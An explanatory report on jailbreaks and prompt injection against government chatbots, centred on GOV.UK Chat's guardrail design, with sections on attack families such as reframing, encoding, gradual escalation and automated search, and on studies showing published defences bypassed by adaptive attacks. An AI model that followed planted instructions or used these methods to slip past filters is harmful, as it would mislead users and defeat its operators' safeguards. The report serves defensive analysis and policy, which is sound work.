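# Jailbreaks and prompt manipulation: how far guardrails can protect public-sector chatbots

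## How a public-service chatbot is guarded, and what counts as a bypass

A public-service chatbot is a program that answers people's questions about government in ordinary language. Recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), which a company has trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one piece at a time, and then trained further to write replies that read as helpful. An LLM can explain maternity pay, but it can just as fluently write a limerick, take sides in an election or describe a benefit that does not exist. A government department wants the chatbot to do little beyond explaining its services, so it adds guardrails, meaning any measures that keep a chatbot's inputs or outputs within set limits.

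People can defeat guardrails by how they word their messages, and text planted in a document can have the same effect when the model reads it. The consequences for a public service depend a good deal on how the service is built and what the model can access. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, is a convenient example because its team has published much of its design.

### GOV.UK Chat and who can use it

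The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in 2023. It first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude models, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS ran two public pilots before the launch. One offered a web version to 10,136 people, and the other gave 641 people a version inside the GOV.UK phone app (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

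The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened Chat to everyone with the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, Trendall reported, so about 1.4% had tried the chatbot.

To use GOV.UK Chat, a person needs the GOV.UK app and a GOV.UK One Login account, and has to opt in. Android phones must run version 10 or later, which Computer Weekly said in May 2026 meant handsets from 2019 on. Chat is not yet publicly available on the website, though the Government Digital Service (GDS) said in March that it would start testing a web version later in the year. The sources disagree about where the tool is available. The department's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier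 access to government support*, offered it to people across the UK, but GDS's roadmap page, *GOV.UK app*, limited the app to England and Wales as of late November 2026. GDS still calls Chat experimental, most recently in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026).

### One question through the system

Most of the detail about the checks comes from two Government Digital Service (GDS) documents. GDS published the official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, on 7 October 2025, when Chat was a four-week test for at most 2,000 people. The engineers' notes on the filters, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, are dated 22 April 2026, after Chat opened to all app users. GDS may well have changed the checks since then.

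A new parent might type a sample question from the launch announcement: "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?"

In October 2025, the first check used software without AI to compare each message with a few fixed patterns, such as a phone number, an email address or sixteen digits in a row. If anything matched, the system rejected the message and told the user. The parent's question matches none of these patterns, so it passes. A question containing a name and a diagnosis would probably pass too, since neither has a fixed pattern. The Government Digital Service accepted in its record that the model will process personal data that gets past this check, and thought it "very likely" that the final check would keep such data out of the answer.

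The jailbreak check comes next. As of April 2026, it sends the user's question to a language model, which returns either pass or fail. A model or model call that labels messages as allowed or blocked is called a classifier. Many classifiers are small models trained for that one job, but GDS gets the same effect by giving a general model a narrow instruction.

A message that passes goes to the question router, which labels it by what the user seems to want. The labels include greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an engineering account by the Government Digital Service (GDS) of the version it tested in 2025. The label determines the kind of response. Chat does not give advice, for instance, so it answers a request for advice by suggesting where else to turn. It answers an ambiguous question by asking for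 clarification, a feature GDS added after people in the web pilot phrased things in ways the system could not answer with confidence.

The system now does its first search. It converts the parent's question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches a database for passages with similar numbers. In October 2025 that database held about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK. GDS had filtered out types of document likely to contain personal data, along with content it thought unsuitable for a chatbot. Software had then split the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, or "chunks". (Ministers and GDS now usually speak of 80,000 pages of guidance. The number changes daily, and the two figures may not count the same thing.) A further step favours passages that are current and come from suitable types of document. The Government Digital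 Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a new parent, for whom the result would combine material from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education.

The question and the passages then go to the main model, which uses them to write an answer. Fetching relevant documents for a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In October 2025 the main model was Claude Sonnet 4, but GDS built the system so that newer models could replace it.

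The model receives the question and the passages along with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. GDS uses it to tell the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, write in GOV.UK style, and ignore what it learned in training. The last instruction doesn't remove what the model learned, so a user who gets the model to disregard the instruction can still draw on its knowledge of subjects such as poetry or party politics.

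*Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), a Government Digital Service technical note from July, suggests that the system prompt had a fixed part and a changing part, and that the changing part contained the retrieved passages. If so, the model received GDS's rules and the text of web pages in the same block of text.

Before the parent sees the draft answer, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules and returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft breaks. The Government Digital Service (GDS) notes of April 2026 list personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules exclude. An answer that passes appears on the phone with links to its source pages, without an official reading it first. GDS relies on the user to follow the links and check the answer.

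All this took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, and people wanted it faster. One remedy is streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. The Government Digital Service (GDS) roadmap schedules it for March 2027. GDS has said that streaming requires redesigning some guardrails. A filter that needs the finished answer can't check it until after the user has started reading.

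### Four kinds of guardrail

The oldest layer of protection in this chain is trained refusal. Anthropic, like other developers, trains its models to decline certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. GDS does no training of its own, so it relies on the refusals already in the model, and these may shift whenever it changes model. They also do little to address a government's particular worries. There is no reason for a general-purpose model to refuse to write a limerick about a football club or give a view on which party has the better tax policy. An operator who wants to keep those off an official channel has to add further protection.

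An input filter acts on the user's message before the main model answers it. In GOV.UK Chat, the personal-data pattern check and the jailbreak check are both input filters. The pattern check is easy to predict and always gives the same result for the same message. The jailbreak check uses a language model to assess the message, which makes it far more flexible but also lets the message's wording influence the result.

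Output filters check the chatbot's answer, so they can catch a bad one whatever wording produced it. GDS added its output filter in July 2024, after red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the red team had produced problem cases that GDS did not believe it could fix by rewriting the system prompt. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. It chose a single call covering every rule, while noting that such a complex prompt carried its own risk of failure. The model then was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The April 2026 notes still describe one reply that lists every broken rule, so the single-call design appears to have stayed in place after the model changed.

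The same 2024 note singles out false positives, harmless messages that a guardrail blocks, as something to watch in live use. For example, an overcautious filter might block a tenant's question about what makes an eviction illegal because it contains the word "illegal". GDS considered the opposite error, letting something inappropriate through, acceptable in a closed pilot, but Chat is no longer a closed pilot.

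The remaining kind is a limit on scope. Some scope limits depend on a model's behaviour, and others on how the system is built. "Answer only from GOV.UK guidance" is an instruction to the model, and the router's sorting also depends on a model's judgement. GOV.UK Chat has no connection to the passport database, so no wording of a question can make it fetch a record from there. Official descriptions present both kinds of limit as things that Chat "does not do", but a cleverly worded message threatens only those that depend on a model's behaviour.

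GDS also monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for human review. This helps it fix the filters, but only after the user has seen the answer.

### Jailbreaks, injections and leaked instructions

A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a chatbot produce something its guardrails are meant to prevent, even if the output is harmless. For example, a user might get a limerick about a football club from a chatbot whose operator meant to rule out limericks, by presenting the request as part of a question about the club's tax position.

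It is less clear whether the Government Digital Service (GDS) would count the limerick as a jailbreak, because its definition has changed. In November 2024, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defined jailbreaking as deliberately manipulating a model into producing "inappropriate or harmful content", which hardly describes the limerick. By October 2025, the GDS record had a wider definition that covered any output "outside its intended use", which includes the limerick. The March 2026 account of the pilots, which mentions 508 jailbreak attempts, went back to inappropriate or harmful responses. Any such count depends on which definition the people counting used.

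A wrong answer to an honest question is not a jailbreak under any of these definitions. GDS puts the accuracy of Chat's answers at 90% and treats inaccurate answers as a separate risk with separate remedies. The distinction matters when a screenshot of an odd answer circulates, because the image may not show whether the user manipulated the chatbot to get it.

Prompt injection is a method in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions competing with the operator's. In direct prompt injection, the text is in the user's own message. For example, a user writes what looks like a new standing instruction to talk like a pirate, and the chatbot then explains council tax in that style. Since the operator meant to prevent this result, the injection is also a jailbreak, and many writers loosely use the two terms interchangeably.

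Indirect prompt injection differs in that the user may be innocent. The instructions sit in a document, message or web page that the model reads and then follows. For example, a page about garden sheds might include a line in white type on a white background, asking any AI system to end its summary with the word "banana". Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the page could then get a summary ending in "banana" without ever having seen the line. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. GOV.UK Chat appears to offer little opportunity for this attack, because it retrieves only from GOV.UK pages and an attacker would first have to get the line into official guidance. An assistant that reads emails or uploaded letters has no such protection.

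System-prompt disclosure occurs when a chatbot reveals its operator's standing instructions. A user might learn, for example, that the Government Digital Service (GDS) tells the model to write in GOV.UK style, which is no secret. GDS has published the program code of Chat but kept the full prompts private, and its *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. The prompts contain examples of how the system should not behave, some of them in inflammatory language, which could embarrass GDS. GDS had also learned from its own jailbreak testing that having the prompts would give a malicious user a significant advantage. Disclosure is therefore usually a step towards another attack, and the engineers' notes of April 2026 list attempts to expose the prompts among the things an input filter might look for.

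An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to get around a particular defence, and a leaked system prompt is useful for designing one. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given system, so an attacker does not need a new technique for each request.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt works. If a tester tries ten forbidden requests twenty times each, and each request gets through once, the rate is 5% by attempts and 100% by requests. An operator with millions of casual users might care more about the rate by attempts, but the rate by requests is the relevant one against a single patient attacker.

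GDS does not claim that Chat will resist every jailbreak attempt. Its outside testers, including the government's AI Security Institute, found Chat resilient overall but told GDS that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. This limitation applies to language models in general, and how much it matters depends on what the model can access.

### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an assistant such as GOV.UK Chat can reach only published pages. According to its October 2025 privacy notice, the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK Chat*, it has no access to services such as Universal Credit or to anything people submit when they apply for a passport. It also reads the user's earlier messages, which *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describes as context for interpreting new questions. The service keeps conversations on its servers for 12 months, so it holds some private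 material, but GDS staff are responsible for protecting these records, which are not part of the database the chatbot searches.

Other governments have also started with chatbots that provide information. The United States launched America.gov in September 2026 with Google as technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources but cannot yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

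One level up, the assistant can reach the signed-in user's own record, such as their tax account, driving licence or benefit claim. If it can also act on that record, it is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, for example to search records or submit forms, as well as write text. GDS is moving in this direction. In December 2025 it was exploring simple transactions through Chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. In July 2026, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) announced a test that would show people their own driver and vehicle information in the app. The roadmap schedules the full version of that feature for March 2027, the same month as a more "agentic" Chat. So far GDS has described the app displaying the record, not the chatbot reading it, but the record display and the chatbot will sit behind the same login.

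At the highest level, the assistant can open many people's records through a staff tool. A benefits caseworker might ask it to summarise a claimant's file or find similar cases. Members of the public never type into such a tool, but they write much of what it reads, including the letters, forms and attachments in the file, and any of these could carry an indirect prompt injection. The tool also tends to have the same access as the employee using it, who may have permission to open thousands of files. Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its present task needs. A caseworker's assistant that followed this principle would be able to open only the file under discussion.

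## Three views on what jailbreaks mean for government chatbots

The Government Digital Service (GDS) accepts that someone may jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, and almost everyone who has written seriously about the risk accepts the same of any chatbot. They disagree about how a government should respond. Some security specialists would restrict what the model can reach and treat guardrails as extra protection. The teams that build and run chatbots mostly prefer to add layers of guardrails and keep testing them. Others think ordinary wrong answers are a larger danger than jailbreaks. Few of the organisations hold only one of these views, and nobody quoted here makes the full argument about wrong answers.

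### "A guardrail is not a security boundary"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the clearest official version of this argument in December 2025, in a blog post for security professionals by its technical director for platforms research, David C. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* begins with a much older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a badly built site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's text separately, so the database can't run the text as a command.

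Language models have no equivalent fix, because instructions and outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark which parts of the text come from outside, but David C sees both as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and outside text to a technology that doesn't have one.

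The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model has no dependable internal separation between instructions and the other text it reads.
2. Anyone whose text reaches the model may therefore be able to direct it. Guardrails make this less likely without ruling it out.
3. An attacker can reword and retry, so a security boundary has to hold every time.
4. A government should therefore assume that an attacker can use whatever access the model has, and should give the model no access that the attacker ought not to have.

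The third premise comes mainly from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors advertise guardrails that catch 95% of attacks, when in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

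David C calls a large language model (LLM) an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged person tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that anyone can fix this weakness in an LLM, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one.

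David C endorses a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A chatbot that reads only what its user types would be limited to the user's own access. The rule is more restrictive for a benefits caseworker's assistant. When it reads a claimant's letter, it could see and do only what the claimant may, even though the caseworker is using it. Willison's own test is looser. He warns against combining private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out, so a designer can remove any one of the three. However, the test concerns stolen data, and an assistant could pass it and still let a planted instruction alter someone's claim.

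Neither writer would object much to GOV.UK Chat as it now stands, at least on these grounds, because a user who took complete control of the model would still reach no records. Willison treats jailbreaking, in which a chatbot embarrasses its owner, as a separate problem from prompt injection and mostly a lesser one. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss both.

The UK Government's *AI Playbook principles* also support this view, telling departments to limit tools to the data they need for the task. David C accepts much of the case for layers, advising developers to make attacks harder and to log enough to spot an attacker who is still refining an attempt. The post's warning is about products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

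### "Layers make the risk manageable"

GDS's own testers had already managed to jailbreak Chat before its first large pilot, as the Government Digital Service disclosed in November 2024. Its case for going ahead all the same runs like this:

1. Nobody can remove the risk of a jailbreak altogether.
2. Harmful output normally takes a deliberate effort to produce, so ordinary users are very unlikely to see it.
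3. Separate checks on the question and the answer catch much of what the model alone would let through, and red-teaming and live monitoring show the team where to improve them.
4. The service saves people time and helps them find what they need.
5. It is therefore reasonable to run the service and manage the risk that remains.

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from the pilots. The Government Digital Service reported that Chat's guardrails prevented all 508 attempts to jailbreak it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, had told the House of Lords the same about the October 2025 pilot, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

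This is encouraging but weak evidence. With no successes in 508 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. That figure also assumes that future attackers will resemble the people in the pilots, most of whom probably had little reason to persist. And GDS could count only the attempts it noticed, so the 508 would not include a jailbreak that got past both the filters and the monitoring.

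The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than the headline suggests. GDS reported that 73% of app users surveyed found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but its method notes list only 45 survey responses for the app study. The web pilot was much larger and included 99 timed usability tests.

Anthropic, which makes the models behind Chat, argues similarly about a riskier product. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* deals with an agent that reads web pages and clicks on things for its user. Anthropic trains the model on simulated pages containing planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Classifiers scan outside text as it comes in, and human testers keep looking for new attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an automated adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. About 1% of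 its attacks worked, which Anthropic said "still represents meaningful risk".

Test results had improved again by July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with two further layers of protection switched on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny that month as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

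These results are the best evidence for the layered approach, and they are hard to reconcile with any claim that guardrails achieve nothing. But they cover only instructions planted in web pages, so they can't be used to estimate how often a user could jailbreak GOV.UK Chat. One of the extra layers scans incoming text for hidden instructions. The other blocks dangerous actions before they happen, which is closer to what David C recommends, except that David C wants such safeguards to work without a language model.

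Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in ten. One attack in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the rate could be nearly one in ten if the same tricks work on both. GOV.UK Chat's two main filters examine different text, which should help, but both rely on a language model, so they may well share some weaknesses.

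### "Wrong answers to honest questions matter more"

The third view starts with the people who aren't attacking the chatbot. They accounted for nearly all the traffic in GDS's pilot, which had 508 jailbreak attempts compared with about 26,500 questions, or roughly one attempt for every 52 questions.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, has done the most to document what can go wrong for them. In 2026 it released a test set of more than 22,000 questions and answers generated from GOV.UK pages, described in full in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The models it tested were generally accurate, but each had a "long tail" of bad answers. One said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland,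 where it isn't available. The models rarely said they didn't know, and their accuracy fell when the researchers prompted them to be brief.

The Open Data Institute worries that such errors could do severe harm that nobody sees. Someone who is wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, and the mistake wouldn't show up in filter logs or complaints.

The argument, put together from several sources, goes:

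1. Nearly everyone who uses a government chatbot asks an honest question.
2. Some of them get a wrong answer that sounds right, and they have reason to believe it because it comes from the government.
3. A person who jailbreaks an information chatbot knows that they have done so, and mostly gets text they could have found elsewhere.
4. A government should therefore put accuracy ahead of resistance to jailbreaks.

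GDS's own research supports the second premise. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility of the GOV.UK name. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a similar point from Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who said when the ODI launched its research that the danger lies partly in how far people trust an answer that sounds plausible. GDS asks users to check its answers, and the accountants' body ICAEW likewise advises caution in *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026). How much an ordinary user can do with such a warning is debatable. VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying that a comparable warning for an Anthropic product, which told users to look out for signs of prompt injection,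 isn't fair on people who don't program.

The third premise draws on *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may look just like a normal email because the harm is in the page it links to, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They also ask researchers to measure *marginal* risk, meaning the risk a system adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. By that measure, a jailbroken GOV.UK Chat that writes a rude poem or a persuasive email adds almost no risk, since other chatbots will write both.

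But neither source makes the whole argument. The ODI's announcement doesn't discuss jailbreaks, so it doesn't rank them below wrong answers. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about misuse. They set aside the problem of people relying too much on flawed answers, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. Their main recommendation, that defences against misuse should sit mostly outside the model, brings them closer to David C. They also think spotting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model, which fits GDS's reliance on monitoring. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor leave some room for this, since they don't call training or red-teaming useless.

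The ODI's results also need some care, because it tested general-purpose models and all the mistakes it chose to print came from fairly small open ones. GOV.UK Chat is already meant to keep its answers close to official sources, as the ODI advises. Even so, GDS's 90% accuracy score means about one in ten assessed answers fell short, often because they were incomplete. A shortfall of that size affects far more people than 508 failed jailbreaks.

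The argument's weak point is its assumption that the person who misuses the chatbot also receives the result. That is true when someone gets GOV.UK Chat to write a limerick, but not in indirect prompt injection, where an attack causes an honest user to get the wrong answer.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the apparent conflict between the three views disappears when they are applied to a particular system. A chatbot that reads only public pages already meets David C's rule, GDS's layers limit the embarrassment, and accuracy is worth spending money on. GDS can consistently hold parts of all three views. It kept personal data out of the search index, put filters around the model and accepted slower answers to improve accuracy. As an assistant gains access to records and the power to act, the views diverge on five questions.

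1. Can anyone rule out a bypass? No one quoted here says so of today's systems, and they differ over the future. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said much the same. Anthropic hopes for agents that handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". Narayanan and Kapoor described jailbreaks in 2024 as "potentially fixable".

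2. What does a bypass cost the attacker? If it takes an expert many hours, GDS can reasonably expect few of them. If one person can find a technique and post it online for everyone else, the cost to the first attacker matters much less.

3. What does a bypass yield? Willison's typical jailbreak yields an embarrassing screenshot. UK Government guidance on prompt risks has something worse in mind, and describes prompt injection as an attempt to reach data or functions that the user has no right to. Both descriptions can be correct, for different systems.

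4. Do controls outside the model hold when the guardrails fail? David C's advice depends on their doing so, and they have a price, because an agent with tight limits can do fewer useful things. Willison accepts that price but isn't sure that every such control works. Commenting on one proposed design, which would pass an agent only strictly formatted information from outside, Willison wondered whether even names of up to 30 characters would leave a creative attacker enough room.

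5. When does a bypass justify taking a service offline? Willison (2025) quotes *The Economist* on the delivery firm DPD, which switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. GDS would presumably patch the filter and carry on after a similar incident. David C's test would turn on what else the attacker could have reached. Anyone who puts accuracy first might ask why a swear word should close a service when a wrong answer about a benefit does not.

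## Whether any guardrail can be made impossible to bypass

A guardrail that nobody could bypass would have to block every forbidden answer, however the user asked for it, and still let ordinary questions through. Blocking alone is easy, since a chatbot can refuse everything. Doing both is hard, partly because of how language models process text and how companies train models and filters to refuse.

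### Instructions and data in one stream

Parameterised queries are a complete fix for SQL injection. If someone types a fragment of a command into a search box, the database looks for a record with that name. This works whatever the user types, because the database engine receives the command and the user's text separately.

Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but programmers took a long time to adopt the fix everywhere, and David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

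A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, and only the labels that developers put around each part show where it came from. These labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to act on them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels affect a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as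 coming from the user. The labels made almost no difference because the model was identifying the speaker by writing style.

This confusion predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is only a correlation, but another experiment suggests that an attack's style affects whether it works. When the researchers reworded attacks to keep the argument but no longer imitate a trusted source, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

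A model might resist a planted instruction because it recognises where the text came from, or because the text resembles attacks in its training. Only recognising the source would also protect it against new attacks. Ye and colleagues think today's defences depend mostly on resemblance to known attacks, which would explain why models do well on standard tests but fail against people who try something new.

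### What refusal training leaves uncovered

Most jailbreaks come from the user, whose message the model is supposed to act on, rather than from planted text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how companies train models to refuse, and later researchers still use their explanation.

One weakness that jailbreaks exploit is known as competing objectives. Companies train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible. But a user can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way, and the model may then comply.

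The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It can therefore understand requests in forms that its refusal training never covered, and may answer them instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. They tested 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming and another 317 that they generated themselves. The attacks worked on all 32, and on more than 96% of the requests overall. Those models are long out of date, and their rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the explanation has lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

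Wei and colleagues also doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from the training itself and a more capable model has more abilities for refusal training to cover. Developers can still extend refusal training, and Anthropic's falling attack rates suggest that this helps.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) also has to enforce its own rules, which refusal training doesn't cover. When it wants Chat to stick to official guidance, its instruction has to outweigh the model's general training to be helpful.

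### Filters weaker than the models they guard

An operator can add a separate filter, but it may be less able to interpret messages than the model it protects. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself. Operators have good reasons to use a simpler filter, though, because filters run on every message and small ones are cheap and fast.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, used prompts that a light filter lacked the computing power to decipher. Three public chat services answered all 12 of their forbidden requests, and a fourth answered 11. A strong reasoning model caught these attacks when the researchers used it as the filter, but it took about 70 times as long as a fast classifier.

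GOV.UK Chat uses a general language model for its jailbreak check, which should narrow the gap. How much depends on which model GDS uses and how long GDS lets it run. Users already wanted faster answers, so GDS has little time for a slower check.

### Four families of attack

Most published attacks belong to one of four families, though attackers often combine them.

Reframing disguises the purpose of a request by presenting it as fiction, a hypothetical case or part of a legitimate task. For example, a user might ask for a limerick as part of a question about a football club's tax position. Reframing exploits the conflict between helpfulness and refusal, because the new setting makes the request look like one the model should help with.

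Encoding a request or translating it into another language changes its form but not its purpose. The main model can still process the request, but its refusal training may not have covered that form, and a simple filter may not detect it.

In gradual escalation, the user begins with something the chatbot allows and moves towards the forbidden answer in small steps, none of which looks like an attack. A filter that judges each message separately can miss where the conversation is heading. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites earlier studies in which attacks over many turns succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on models whose developers have published their inner workings. Circuit breakers, a well-regarded training method, still let through 54.2% of attacks.

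Automated search uses a program, often another language model, to try a message, check the result and revise the message. Any request can be worded in a huge number of ways, and the attacker needs only one that gets past the defence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave such a program hundreds of rounds to extract secrets they had placed in a model's instructions. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more rounds but also revealed them all.

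It is hard to say which family of attacks works best. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared several types of single-message attack on seven small open models. A language model acting as judge rated 62.3% of responses to encoded requests as at least partly harmful, against 53.4% for hypothetical framing, 14.0% for role play and 7.7% for plain requests. But it rated only 7.1% of the responses to encoded requests as fully harmful, and nobody has properly checked its labels against human ones. The ranking is plausible given what Wei and colleagues found, but the percentages are provisional.

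### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Developers have proposed defences against all of these attacks, and many reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether those results would hold against attackers who knew which defences they faced. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that depend on such defences.

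The study covers 12 published defences of four kinds. Some add wording to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Others train the model further on examples of attacks. A third group puts a separate detector before or after the model. The last group runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as giving the model a secret word to repeat and seeing whether the incoming text stops it from doing so.

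The attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing a message, scoring the result, keeping the promising attempts and revising them. One version used the model's internal calculations to guide the changes, another trained an attacking model to improve with practice, and a third had a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

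| Kind of defence | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Added wording | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

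In earlier tests, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a standard set of agent tasks, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same kind of test. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks that come with those tasks.

Nasr and colleagues blame the way developers had tested their defences. Many had used a fixed set of known attacks that predated the defence and often resembled the examples used to build it. A model can learn to recognise those examples and still fail against a new attack. Other developers had run automated attacks, but with little computing power and general-purpose tools that they had not adapted to the defence. In both cases, a score near zero showed mainly that old attacks no longer worked.

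These results apply only partly to a working service. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their automated attacks on detectors, they also gave the attacker each detector's confidence score, which a sensible operator would keep private. They mostly tested defences one at a time, though they report that combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. They still think detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

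The competition's participants had limited information and feedback, yet between them they succeeded in every scenario, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the attackers' advantages. On a selected subset, the automated search had a 69% success rate, compared with 100% for the participants.

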